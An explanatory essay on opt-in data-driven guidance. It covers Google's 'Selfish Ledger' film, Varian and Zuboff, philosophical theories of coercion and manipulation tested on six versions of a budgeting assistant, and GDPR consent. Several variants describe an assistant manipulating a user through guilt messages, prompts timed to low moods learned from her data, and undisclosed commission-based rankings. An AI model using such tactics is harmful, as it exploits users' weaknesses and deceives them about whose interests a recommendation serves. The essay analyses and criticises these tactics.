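# Can a company's data about its users serve the users' own goals? Opt-in guidance, persuasion and manipulation

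## A proposal to guide users toward goals they choose

Companies that run search engines, online shops, phones and AI assistants keep detailed records of what their users do. They use these records to improve their services and, in many cases, to sell advertising. Some designers and writers have imagined a service in which a person names a goal, such as eating better or saving a fixed sum each month, and the company uses what it knows about them to steer them toward it. People disagree about whether a company would do this faithfully, especially when its income comes from advertisers or sellers.

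Behavioural data are records of what a person does, such as searches, purchases, movements, viewing time and conversations with an assistant. A supermarket loyalty card adds to these records at every checkout. A personal profile is what a company stores or infers about one person from such data, and it can contain things the person never said. If someone starts buying nappies every week, the shop may record that they have a baby. An arrangement is opt-in if it starts only after the user actively agrees to it, for example by ticking an empty box. A box that is already ticked does not count. The stated goal is the aim the user has told the system. Guidance means the prompts, rankings, defaults or advice meant to move the user toward that goal. For example, a banking app might suggest a transfer to savings on payday, or a grocery site might list the cheaper brand first for a customer who asked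 for help with a budget.

### The Selfish Ledger

The clearest statement of the idea is *The Selfish Ledger*, a nine-minute film that the designer Nick Foster made for viewers inside Google. The technology site The Verge obtained and published it in May 2018. The accompanying article, *Google's Selfish Ledger is an unsettling vision of Silicon Valley social engineering* (Savov, 2018), dates the film to late 2016 and describes Foster as head of design at X, the laboratory for long-shot projects that began as Google X. But Foster (2021), in *Designing for the Unknown*, recalls making it at Google in 2017, before moving to X.

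The film opens with the theory, associated with Lamarck, that living things pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Foster, who narrates, grants that the theory may have failed in genetics but uses it as a metaphor for data. (The title plays on Richard Dawkins's book *The Selfish Gene*.) By using their phones, people build up what Foster calls a ledger, a record of their "actions, decisions, preferences, movement, and relationships". Foster then asks what would happen if the ledger, so far only a record, had a "volition or purpose", and if people thought of themselves as custodians of the data rather than its owners.

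A feature called Resolutions by Google lets the user pick a life goal from a menu on the phone. Tracy, in *This creepy internal video is every reason we fear Google*, lists three options: eat more healthily, protect the environment, and support local businesses. The phone then suggests ways to pursue the goal during ordinary errands, such as sharing the ride when hailing an Uber or buying local produce when ordering groceries. Reisinger (2018), in *Google's Hypothetical 'Selfish Ledger' Imagines Collecting All Your Data to Push You*, gives the example of a user who wants to lose weight. The software detects that the user is shopping for food and suggests a healthier item. This fits the description of opt-in guidance reasonably well, because the user agrees to it, chooses the goal, and can ignore the prompts.

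Google, however, wrote the list of goals that users would choose from. Futurism's *Internal, Speculative Google Video Shows How To Globally Model Human Behavior* quotes narration saying that the goals would probably concern health or the environment, "to reflect Google's values as an organization". Many users share those values, but someone who wanted above all to spend less would not find that goal among the three Tracy lists. In the grocery example, as Tracy describes it, a user who has chosen to eat more healthily gets a recommendation for locally grown bananas. These are not obviously healthier than bananas from far away, and buying local serves a different goal on the list, which this user did not choose.

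The system then tries to collect data it lacks. In the film's example, the software has no figure for the user's body weight, so it picks out a bathroom scale that the user might like to buy, and later it designs and 3D-prints one itself. At this stage, Foster says, "suggestions may be converted not by the user but by the ledger itself". A scale could well help a person who is trying to lose weight. But the system offers it because the user's weight is missing from the record, and it would offer one for the same reason to a user whose only chosen goal was to support local shops.

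Foster finally turns to whole populations and proposes to treat user data as something that outlives the user. The software would compare each newcomer's short trail with the mass of older records to predict the newcomer's decisions more accurately. According to the narration, repeating this often enough might yield a "species-level understanding of complex issues such as depression, health, and poverty", and The Verge describes a system that guides the behaviour of whole populations to solve such problems. An individual can pick a resolution from a menu, but somebody has to decide for a population what a solution to poverty would look like. In *Google's Malicious Determinism*, a talk given in the year of the leak, Reinhold (2018) objected that Google and its artificial intelligence would make that decision. Over the film's nine minutes, the choice of goal passes from the user to the company,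 and then to society as the company understands it.

X told The Verge that its design team had made the film years earlier as a thought experiment to provoke debate, and that it was "not related to any current or future products". A spokesperson said the company understood if people found the film disturbing, because "it is designed to be". This technique is called speculative design. Designers build a convincing prototype of something nobody has decided to make, so that colleagues can argue about its consequences in advance. Foster's account is consistent with X's reply. According to Foster, the film begins like an ordinary product pitch and gradually becomes more troubling, so that viewers ask themselves where they would draw the line. It then leaked without that explanation. Foster does not seem to regret the work, and named it as a best design on Disegno's podcast *The Crit #24*.

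So the film is poor evidence of what Google intended. But its first steps were close to existing features, since Savov points out that Google Maps and the Google Assistant were already making suggestions based on users' locations and habits. The film is more useful as an argument in stages, each a modest extension of the one before. Anyone who accepts Resolutions but objects to guiding populations has to say which extension violated the user's original agreement.

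Some writers would keep the ledger but give the user control of it. *Better visions of ourselves* welcomes the idea of a personal record that helps people learn about themselves, but would let individuals decide which data goes into it and what other people see. *Design Considerations for Data Daemons* (2021) includes a fictional user, Pippa, whose "data concierge" knows her intimately and recommends what to change in the coming month to meet her personal and career goals. It gives her weather app and the transit system just enough data for one journey, with access that expires when she arrives, and gives her employer nothing. The concierge does nearly everything that Foster's ledger does in its early stages, but the goals remain Pippa's throughout. Someone still has to pay for such a concierge, and much of the disagreement is about what happens when the user isn't the one paying.

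### Help that both sides want, or help that someone else buys

Defenders of opt-in guidance argue that it respects users' choices, because users ask for it, and that both sides benefit. If a woman asks her bank to help her save 200 dollars a month, and the bank's app then suggests a transfer on payday, the app is doing what she asked. She gets her savings, and the bank gets a customer with a reason to stay. This is clearly not coercion, but whether it is manipulation depends on which account of manipulation one accepts.

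Critics focus instead on how the company makes money. If restaurants pay for placement, the prompt for a healthier lunch will tend to name a restaurant that pays. The user will have trouble noticing because she sees the suggestion but none of the alternatives the software passed over. Revenue may determine the guidance she gets even though her stated goal hasn't changed. This worry has become more pressing now that some chatbots carry advertising.

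Hal Varian, for many years Google's chief economist, worked out much of the economic case that data about users can serve them. Varian (2010), in *Computer Mediated Transactions*, starts from the fact that most purchases now go through a computer that records them. These records allow better contracts, data analysis, controlled experiments and personalised service. In one example, car renters would gladly keep to the speed limit in return for a lower fee, but the agency cannot offer the deal without a way to check their speed. A transmitter in the boot makes the promise enforceable, so the agency has fewer accidents to insure against and the renter pays less. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Varian adds in a footnote that if drivers differ, those who like to speed may be worse off. This favours making monitoring opt-in,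 since it benefits people who share the goal it supports.

Varian expected the same logic to reach personal advice. The blog post *Privacy is sooo… yesterday* quotes a 2013 talk in which Varian predicted that ordinary people would soon get what the rich already have, including personal assistants, and that digital assistants would be so useful that fears about privacy would come to seem quaint. *Intelligent Technology* (Varian, 2016) repeats the prediction, counts on competition among the big technology companies for rapid progress, and notes that randomised experiments can show which incentives best help people to save. Its examples of technology's "dark side" are terrorists who coordinate more efficiently and people who go on disagreeing, sometimes violently, but not conflicts between an assistant's maker and its user. Yet the published abstract of the 2013 talk, Varian (2014), in *Beyond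 Big Data*, describes customised marketing plans that go "hand in glove" with the assistants, which is roughly the arrangement that worries the critics.

Where Varian answers this worry, he says that customers can go elsewhere. In the 2010 lecture, in a passage quoted in *Personalization and differential pricing* (2010), he argues that firms may gain little from personalised prices when consumers are sophisticated and rivals can enter the market freely. In *Hal Varian on Taking the Academic Approach to Business*, an interview on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, the host asks what a shopper should do if Amazon used all its data to charge each customer a personal price. Varian laughs and replies, "Use Google". This is a fair answer for prices, because two prices are easy to compare. Slanted advice is harder to detect, because the user would have to know what an unslanted adviser would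 have recommended, and a user who knew that would have little need for an adviser.

The 2010 lecture also contains a careful description of a market in which the user is not one of the bargaining parties. A website wants to sell showings of an advertisement, while the advertiser wants to pay only for clicks. Search engines reconcile them with a predicted click rate, which works like an exchange rate:

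bid per showing = bid per click × predicted click rate

An advertiser who offers 2 dollars a click for an advertisement that one viewer in a hundred is likely to click is in effect offering 2 cents a showing. The formula aligns the interests of buyer and seller. Varian remarks that it creates another problem, because an advertiser who pays only for clicks has no direct reason to limit showings, and too many of them use up users' attention. Search companies therefore also have to monitor the quality of advertisements.

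Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, puts this market at the centre of her article on what she calls surveillance capitalism (Zuboff, 2019). In her account, Google at first used its search records only to improve search, so any value in the data went back to users. After the dot-com crash of 2001, with investors pressing for income, the company began using the records to match advertisements with users. Zuboff calls data beyond what a service needs to improve itself "behavioural surplus". Google's revenue rose from 86 million dollars in 2001 to 3.2 billion in 2004. Zuboff describes advertisers as the customers, who bought forecasts of what users would do, and users as the suppliers of the raw material.

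Competition then pushes companies to make better forecasts. They need more data, and then more varied data, from cars and living rooms and eventually from voices and moods. In the end, Zuboff argues, they learn that the surest way to predict behaviour is to intervene and shape it. Her example is *Pokémon Go*, a phone game that led players toward restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits. She also quotes the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, who reckoned that getting even five percent of people to do something they would not otherwise have done involves some loss of self-control by the user. She describes digital assistants such as Amazon's Alexa as collection points for data, "disguised as engines of 'personalization'". Much of this evidence is what people in the business said about their own aims, which is better proof of intent than of effect. In Zuboff's account, whoever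 pays the company chooses the goal, whereas in Foster's film the company's own values displace the user's goal.

Varian and Zuboff sometimes interpret the same kind of device differently. Varian includes a device that stops a car from starting when the buyer has missed a payment among the more efficient contracts that computers allow. In his view, it lets a lender monitor a promise that it could not monitor before. Zuboff lists a car engine that shuts down over a late insurance payment as a technique of behaviour modification, because she thinks it gives a company control over what a person can do next.

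Neither argument settles the case of opt-in guidance on its own. Zuboff criticizes methods that work outside people's awareness, but a person who has picked "eat more healthily" from a menu knows that prompts will follow. Her argument applies to that person only if the company's pursuit of revenue influences the prompts in ways the user cannot see, which would require separate evidence about how companies behave. Varian's rental contract works because both parties can check the speed, whereas shoppers do not yet have a way to check whether a grocery prompt served their diet or the supermarket's margin.

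### Assistants that remember

Much of the software imagined in Foster's film now exists in AI assistants that remember details from earlier conversations. A user can state a goal in her own words instead of choosing from a menu, and the assistant can bring it up weeks later when she asks for a recipe or a cheap flight. If the assistant doesn't know her weight, it can ask, and if it can act on websites, it can fill her shopping basket as well as comment on it. People also tell assistants about their debts and trouble sleeping, so their profiles come to include information that loyalty cards never recorded.

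## How guidance differs from coercion and manipulation

Suppose Carol tells a budgeting app that she wants to save 200 pounds a month. She chose to install the app, set the figure herself, and can delete the app whenever she likes. On payday, the app suggests moving the money into savings. If she ignores the suggestion, the money stays in her current account and nothing else happens. Guidance like this isn't coercion, as long as she can refuse it without penalty.

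### When refusing has a price

Most recent writing on coercion goes back to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his analysis, one person coerces another out of doing something if he aims to stop her, credibly tells her that he will bring about an unwelcome consequence if she does it, and she holds back at least partly to avoid that consequence. A robber who says "your money or your life" meets every condition. A payday suggestion doesn't, because no consequence comes with it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, build on two similar ideas. Allen Wood describes coercion as the removal of all acceptable alternatives, and Joel Rudinow writes of incentives that a person could withstand only through "heroism, madness, or something similarly extraordinary". A notification that a user can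 simply swipe away is not an incentive of that kind.

Guidance is harder to tell from coercion when a company attaches a consequence to refusal, because offers and threats have the same form. Philosophers distinguish them by asking whether refusal would leave the recipient worse off than a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the proposal. A robber who says he will hurt his victim unless she hands over her money is threatening her, because she would otherwise have walked home unharmed. A travel agent only makes an offer, because a customer who declines to pay gets no holiday but wasn't going to get a free one anyway.

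An insurer might charge 40 pounds a month to customers who enrol in a guidance programme and 60 to those who don't. If Carol has been paying 60, declining leaves her price unchanged, so the insurer has made her an offer. If she has been paying 40, declining raises her price, so the insurer has threatened her. The new prices are the same in both cases. If every insurer keeps them for ten years, customers will come to expect to pay 60 pounds, and the lower price will look like a discount.

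Nozick's best-known example shows how baselines can mislead. A slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick thought the slave's own preference between the two baselines should decide which it is. Preferences can't settle every case, though. People would also prefer free electricity, but a utility that cuts off customers who don't pay isn't coercing them. Alan Wertheimer proposed a two-part test for coercion. The proposer must threaten to leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating a right, and she must have no reasonable choice except to give in. An extra 20 pounds a month would fail the second part for most people, because they could reasonably refuse and pay it. It would fail the first part too,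 unless customers have a right to insurance without monitoring.

An employer can apply more pressure because it can threaten dismissal. In *Coercion*, Kiener contrasts two things a boss might say: "Sleep with me or I will fire you" and "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you". On views that define coercion partly in moral terms, only the first is coercive. A delivery firm that requires its drivers to follow a route planner seems to be asking them to do their jobs, but it is much harder to see how letting the firm guide their household spending could be one of their duties. A driver's circumstances also matter because, as Susser and colleagues point out, a threat of dismissal may be easy to resist for someone with other prospects and impossible for someone without them.

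Other philosophers would find coercion even where the employer has only made an offer. Kiener reports David Zimmerman's view that an offer is coercive if the person making it also keeps the recipient from getting something better. For Joel Feinberg, an offer is coercive if the recipient must comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence, whoever caused her predicament. By that standard, a job applicant who can't pay this month's rent may well be coerced if the contract makes enrolment compulsory. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, objects that most accounts follow Nozick in looking for pressure on the victim's will. Anderson looks instead for a large difference in power that one side uses to limit what the other can do, and many employers fit that description.

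The claim that opt-in guidance isn't coercion holds for Carol's app but is doubtful for the employer's. An employee's consent shows very little if her job depended on giving it. Even then, the coercion lies in having to enrol, and she may still be free to ignore every prompt the app sends. A prompt that causes distress may be an exception. Researchers in El Paso put mirrors inside shopping carts to make shoppers more aware of their weight as they bought food. Kiener cites Caloia's argument that the shame this causes some people is a burden, and that a heavy enough burden could make the mirrors coercive.

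### Six versions of the same help

The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished coercion from manipulation in a way that many later writers have used. Coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves those options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). If Raz is right, a budgeting app can be manipulative even when its users are free to say no, because it matters how the app gets them to say yes.

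1. An open reminder. On payday the assistant writes that Carol asked for help saving 200 pounds, that she has 350 left after bills, and that she can move the money now.
2. A chosen default. During set-up Carol reads an explanation of automatic transfers and switches one on. She can cancel it with a tap.
3. A guilt-inducing message. Carol buys a concert ticket, and the assistant writes that she has let her children down again.
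4. A prompt timed to a low mood. The company has worked out from her late-night messages when she feels low, and knows that she agrees to transfers more readily then. It sends her the open reminder, word for word, at those hours.
5. An undisclosed paid recommendation that suits her. The company ranks savings accounts by the commission each bank pays and recommends the top one to Carol. By luck, it also has the best interest rate she could get.
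6. An undisclosed paid recommendation that doesn't suit her. The company ranks accounts in the same way, but this time the top one pays less interest than several others and charges for withdrawals.

All six leave Carol's options unchanged, and in all six she may well end the month with 200 pounds in savings. Philosophers still disagree about which of them are manipulative, because they disagree about what manipulation is.

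### Hidden influence and its critics

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a shorter paper by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting a weakness in how she makes them. Influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand her own choice. The prompt timed to Carol's low mood fits this definition, because she sees an ordinary reminder and has no way of knowing why it came at midnight. Something close to it may already be possible. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook said it had never used such information to target advertisements, but according to Susser and colleagues it didn't deny that it could.

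Their longer paper tests the definition on a person who loves martinis and ought not to drink. In one version, friends openly wave fine martinis in front of her. She may give in, but she knows what they are doing and can weigh it up, so they haven't manipulated her. In the other version, friends who know that she worries about her weight quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. She stays sober, which is what she thought she should do anyway. Susser and colleagues say that these friends have manipulated her, because she took the decision for her own when other people had arranged it. This second case is the one that bears on opt-in guidance, because the friends and the drinker want the same thing. (Whether Carol could excuse such influence by agreeing to it in advance is a question about consent.)

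Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped develop the idea of the nudge, objects that "hidden" is too vague. He asks whether a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that people get by on reliable assumptions, and smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to scare smokers into drinking, the smokers' assumption would be false and the influence hidden. This answer works well for the paid recommendations, because Carol assumes that an assistant she asked for help has picked an account for her sake, and a secret commission makes that assumption false even when the account is a good one.

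Guilt is a harder problem for the hidden-influence account. In an example from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing how guilty this will make her feel, and she cancels. He hides nothing, yet most people would call what he does manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that if Janice couldn't resist the guilt, her father coerced her, and if she could, she gave in to bad reasons. This reply preserves the definition, but it means that an ordinary guilt trip no longer counts as manipulation.

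Klenk (2021), in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds a case involving a personal profile. Zaire, who works in online marketing, keeps seeing advertisements for baby products online as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and who profits from it, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also objects to what the definition implies about victims. If manipulation has to stay hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops being a manipulator once the buyer sees through him, even though he has done nothing differently. Policy-makers might conclude that they should train users to spot tricks instead of stopping the companies that use them. The shorter paper answers part of this objection by making the attempt at concealment central. A discovered trick is then a failed attempt, which a regulator could still punish. But this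 answer doesn't cover the father in Barnhill's story, who never tried to conceal anything.

### Trickery and pressure

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a manipulator to someone operating a machine with levers for belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Iago manipulates Othello with insinuations about a handkerchief. The company manipulates Carol when it recommends an account that doesn't suit her, because it leads her to believe something false about which account is best for her money.

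Noggle's smaller examples are closer to the messages an app might send. In one, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she may soon lose her job, so that she will be too anxious to argue. Her job has nothing to do with the holidays. A message about Carol's children works in much the same way if the concert ticket didn't harm them. The low-mood prompt is a less clear case because Jack creates Jill's anxiety, while the company only waits for a mood that was coming anyway, and its message is true and relevant.

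It also matters whose ideals count, and for Noggle they are the manipulator's. Janice's father sincerely believes that she ought to feel guilty, so he isn't manipulating her. Nor would a designer be manipulating overspenders by shaming them if he sincerely believed they deserved to feel ashamed. In her own version, Barnhill avoids this result by asking whether the influence makes a person fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically or probably against her self-interest. But this test makes the fifth variant difficult, because Carol has been misled about why the company recommended an account that is in fact good for her.

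Nagging is the usual counterexample to accounts that define manipulation as trickery. If the assistant sent the open reminder fourteen times a day until Carol moved the money to make the reminders stop, every message would be true and relevant, and she would not be mistaken about any of them. The *Ethics of Manipulation* entry lists charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail as similar cases.

Pressure accounts work best on these cases. In 1986 Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms. The doctor hasn't persuaded him or forced him. On this view, manipulation lies between persuasion and coercion, where refusing is awkward or unpleasant but still possible. The guilt-inducing message and the fourteen reminders both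 fit this description.

Any trick that can be refused without discomfort is a counterexample to pressure accounts. Carol could easily turn down either paid recommendation. The entry notes that most writers who stress pressure claim only that some manipulation takes this form, so they needn't deny that a secret commission is manipulative too. Rudinow combined the two ideas, counting both deception and playing on a supposed weakness as manipulation, which would include the low-mood prompt. But joining two accounts with an "or" doesn't explain what they have in common. Noggle has since suggested that both work by inducing mistakes. The tricked person ends up with a faulty belief or emotion, and the pressured person acts against her own better judgement. That may not be true of everyone who gives in to nagging, since Carol might sensibly judge that a quiet phone is worth 200 pounds in savings.

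### Reasons, and companies that don't care about them

Other philosophers define manipulation in terms of a person's reasons for acting. The entry quotes Moti Gorin's definition of manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". In Gorin's best example, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, without hiding that he wants her to relapse. He doesn't deceive or threaten her, but Gorin considers this manipulative because he tries to influence her with no regard for what she has reason to do.

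Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons. The victim may fail to do what she has reason to do, or may do it for the wrong reason. The second possibility matters for opt-in guidance. If the guilt message works, Carol does what she said she wanted to do, but because she feels like a bad mother and not because she wants the savings. Renzo rejects the defence that the manipulator was only helping with a goal the other person already had. He argues that a person is free to choose whether and how to pursue her own ends, and that someone who manipulates her into achieving one has made its achievement his own end and imposed it on her.

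One objection in the entry, however, is that there are many kinds of reasons and these accounts don't specify which ones count. In a month when Carol needs a dentist, she has good reason to spend the 200 pounds, but her stated goal is a reason to save it. An assistant that tracks one of these reasons will neglect the other. The friends who posted the articles about calories are a different kind of counterexample. They gave the drinker a true and relevant reason, and she acted on it, so they seem to have helped her respond to her reasons. Anyone who agrees with Susser and colleagues that the friends manipulated her needs another explanation of why what they did was manipulative.

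Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. One party wants another to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it will show her the reasons she has for doing so. The influence can be open or hidden. Klenk applies this to reminders in Headspace, a meditation app. The reminders aren't manipulative if the designers send them to show users why a moment of meditation would be worthwhile, but the same reminders are manipulative if the designers send them to increase engagement (measured use of the app) no matter what. On this view, even the first of Carol's six messages can be manipulative, depending on how the company chose it.

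This account has an advantage when software makes the choices. Philosophers usually assume that a manipulator acts intentionally. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) repeat Marcia Baron's example of an absurd-sounding apology, "I am so sorry that I manipulated you", followed by an assurance that the speaker didn't mean to. But a company might write to people when they feel low without having decided to. Its software might have tried thousands of sending times and kept those that produced the most transfers, without anyone learning that users felt low at those times. Susser and colleagues require intended concealment, so on their account this may not be manipulation. On Klenk's account it is, because nobody cared how the timing worked as long as it did. The *Ethics of Manipulation* entry mentions a related option, blaming designers who took too little care to keep their systems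 from manipulating people.

Critics usually object that defining manipulation as careless influence covers too much. Few shopkeepers try to show customers what reasons they have to buy, and parents often get small children into their coats by whatever means will work. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. His reply is consistent, but it makes the label less useful to critics of guidance. If most selling is manipulative, they still have to explain why a particular app is worse than a shop.

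### Reasoning well toward someone else's ends

Many of the prompts in a guidance system are nudges. The term comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who define a nudge as a way of presenting choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or greatly changing incentives. Their standard example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit at eye level. Susser and colleagues think a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness. By that definition, the cafeteria's placement of fruit is plausibly manipulative, but nutrition labels are not.

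Carol's assistant has to list savings accounts in some order, but it doesn't have to rank banks by commission. Defenders of nudging often reply that some influence is unavoidable, since something has to be at eye level. The entry on manipulation answers with the example of a man on a crowded train. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't mean he may deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

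*Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer 2023) argues that nudges needn't stop people from thinking properly, as is commonly feared, and that this makes one kind of manipulation easier. Parmer says a nudge works by triggering a rule of thumb that a person already uses, such as taking the first option that is good enough. Another such rule is to leave things as they are when one doesn't know enough to choose, which helps explain why defaults are so effective. These can be good rules, especially for people in a hurry, and people can drop them when they see a reason to.

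Parmer then describes a grocer who puts the snacks with the highest profit margins by the entrance, where customers looking for something good enough pick them up. The snacks at the tills are better and cost about the same. The customers have followed a sensible rule, applied their own standards, and could have walked on. The grocer has still manipulated them into serving his ends, and he relied on their normal reasoning to do it. His method works best on customers who are happy with what they get. Carol might likewise see that the first account on the list meets her needs and open it. If asked whether the assistant had helped, she would sincerely say yes, even if the company had put that account first for the commission, so her satisfaction would be poor evidence that the guidance had served her.

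Designers can use goals for their own ends in the same way. Susser and colleagues describe messages that Uber sent to drivers who were trying to stop work, such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" The app supplied that target, not the driver, and people's attachment to reaching targets was meant to keep them on the road. A budgeting assistant would be doing something similar if it congratulated Carol on her 200 pounds, a figure she had chosen, and told her she was only 15 pounds away from a new record, which she had not chosen as a goal.

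The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the word "hypernudge" in 2017 for nudges that run on large amounts of data. Susser and colleagues use the term for nudges that are harder to resist because they are hidden and target a particular person's weaknesses. The software rearranges the options based on how that person responds. The grocer arranges one shop for everybody, so a suspicious customer can walk around it, compare the shelves and ask her neighbours what they bought. Carol has nothing to compare her screen with, because it may look different from everyone else's and different again tomorrow.

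### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein say that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The grocer fails this test if his customers would have preferred the snacks at the tills, and so does the company when it recommends the worse account. This standard seems ideal for opt-in guidance, where the user has already stated her judgement.

People's judgements change, though. Carol wants to save on payday, but she wants a concert ticket when the tickets go on sale. A year later she might be glad that she went. Parmer quotes a passage in which Thaler and Sunstein call decisions bad if people wouldn't have made them with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This standard judges Carol's decisions by what an ideal version of her would choose, which somebody else has to work out. The entry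 on manipulation cites a complaint of this kind by Sarah Skwire against the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. Skwire thinks they call certain sales practices manipulative because they themselves find the resulting purchases too irrational to explain otherwise.

Defenders of opt-in guidance can reply that the company doesn't need to guess, because Carol told it. That is a good answer for the figure of 200 pounds. But she didn't say which bank she wanted, how hard to push her, or what to do in the month when the boiler breaks, and the company decides those things.

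The standard also applies to outcomes, not to the methods used to reach them. The entry gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. Few people would blame him, and she would probably thank him later, but it would still have been better to find an honest way to help her. Susser and colleagues similarly argue that the cafeteria may be manipulative but justified by the good it does. Anyone defending the guilt message this way would have to show that the open reminder wouldn't have worked just as well.

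### Where the accounts agree

None of these philosophers discusses Carol, so the verdicts below come from applying their definitions to the six variants.

| Variant | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Response to reasons | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open reminder | No | No | No | No | Depends on why the company sends it |
| Chosen default | No | No | No | No | No, if the company meant the explanation to show her the reasons |
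| Guilt-inducing message | No, she can see it | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company chose it only because it works |
| Prompt timed to a low mood | Yes, if the company intended it | Unclear, since the company didn't cause the mood | No | Yes, if the aim is to catch her when she weighs things badly | Yes |
| Undisclosed paid recommendation that suits her | Yes | Yes for Noggle, doubtful for Barnhill | No | Doubtful, since she has good reason to accept | Yes |
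| Undisclosed paid recommendation that doesn't suit her | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The accounts agree most closely at the two ends of the table. The open reminder and the chosen default are acceptable on all of them if the company cares whether Carol can see her reasons. The recommendation that doesn't suit her is manipulative on every account except pressure, and most defenders of pressure accounts never claimed that those accounts cover every case. The guilt message is manipulative on four of the five accounts, at least if it is as unfair to her as it sounds.

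Some writers doubt that a single definition will fit all these cases. Cohen (2025) says in *An Elusive Concept* that philosophers still lack a broad theory of manipulation, and Sunstein, who has proposed a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose. Barnhill has suggested asking which feature of an influence prompted the complaint and whether that feature is a problem. In the paid recommendations, the feature is easy to identify, and the company could remove it by ranking the accounts by what they would earn Carol and telling her about any commission. Disclosure wouldn't fix the guilt message, because she already sees how it works.

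The paid recommendation that suits Carol divides the accounts of manipulation most sharply. Defenders of guidance like this case best, since Carol, the company and the bank all gain. Susser and colleagues would object that she doesn't know why she is seeing that bank account, and Klenk would object that the company never considered whether it was right for her. These objections matter even while she is earning the best rate available, because if another bank offers a higher commission next month, the company will recommend that bank's account instead, and the message on her screen will look the same.

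## What a user agrees to by opting in

When Carol set up her budgeting app, she tapped a button marked "I agree". She may have meant that the company could collect records of her spending, that it should pursue her goal of saving 200 pounds a month, and perhaps even that it could influence her by certain means, such as messages timed to her moods. Agreeing to one of these doesn't imply agreeing to the others. Most people let their bank record every payment without wanting its opinion of their shopping, and a person who asks for help with saving hasn't asked anyone to make her feel guilty. Defenders of opt-in guidance say that the user agreed to it, but that is true only if she agreed to the goal and the means as well as the data.

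### One click on a Google account

In 2022 members of BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, complained to data protection authorities about Google's account sign-up process. BEUC's *Complaint to the [Data Protection Authority] under Article 77(1)*, the model text for these complaints, reproduces the sign-up screens. A new user had to choose between "express personalisation", which took one step, and "manual personalisation", which took five steps and ten clicks. The express route switched on three settings. Web & App Activity saved searches, locations and synced browsing history. YouTube History saved what the user watched and searched for on YouTube. Ad Personalisation used those records, along with activity on other companies' sites and apps, to choose advertisements. Google said the settings would give users faster searching, better video recommendations and ads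 that are "more useful to you".

Anyone who clicked the express button could see that Google would collect data, but it was harder to tell what goals the data would serve. A user who wanted faster searches was also supplying data to Google's advertising business, and BEUC says that for the first two settings, users had to click a "Learn more" link to find this out. Users learned even less about how Google would use the records to influence what they watched or bought, as the option itself mentioned only "tailored content and ads". BEUC says Google took one click as agreement to all of this.

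The user in the complaint chose the manual option and still switched everything on. They wanted YouTube to remember where a video had stopped, but the same switch also made their viewing history available for advertising. According to an internal Google document that came out in an American lawsuit, the company relied on such data to improve its products and increase its advertising revenue, "neither of which benefit individual users directly".

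### Conditions of valid consent

Consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong a person. A surgeon who operates without it commits battery, however skilful the operation. Philosophers who write about medical consent generally require that the patient is competent to decide, understands what the doctor proposes, and chooses voluntarily, without someone else controlling her decision. Her consent covers only what she agreed to, so agreeing to have her appendix removed doesn't permit the surgeon to remove her gallbladder. She can also usually withdraw her consent, whereas a person can't cancel a promise just by changing her mind.

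The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains a similar list. Article 4(11) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear action. Under Article 7, a company that asks for consent in a document about several things must keep the request "clearly distinguishable from the other matters", and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

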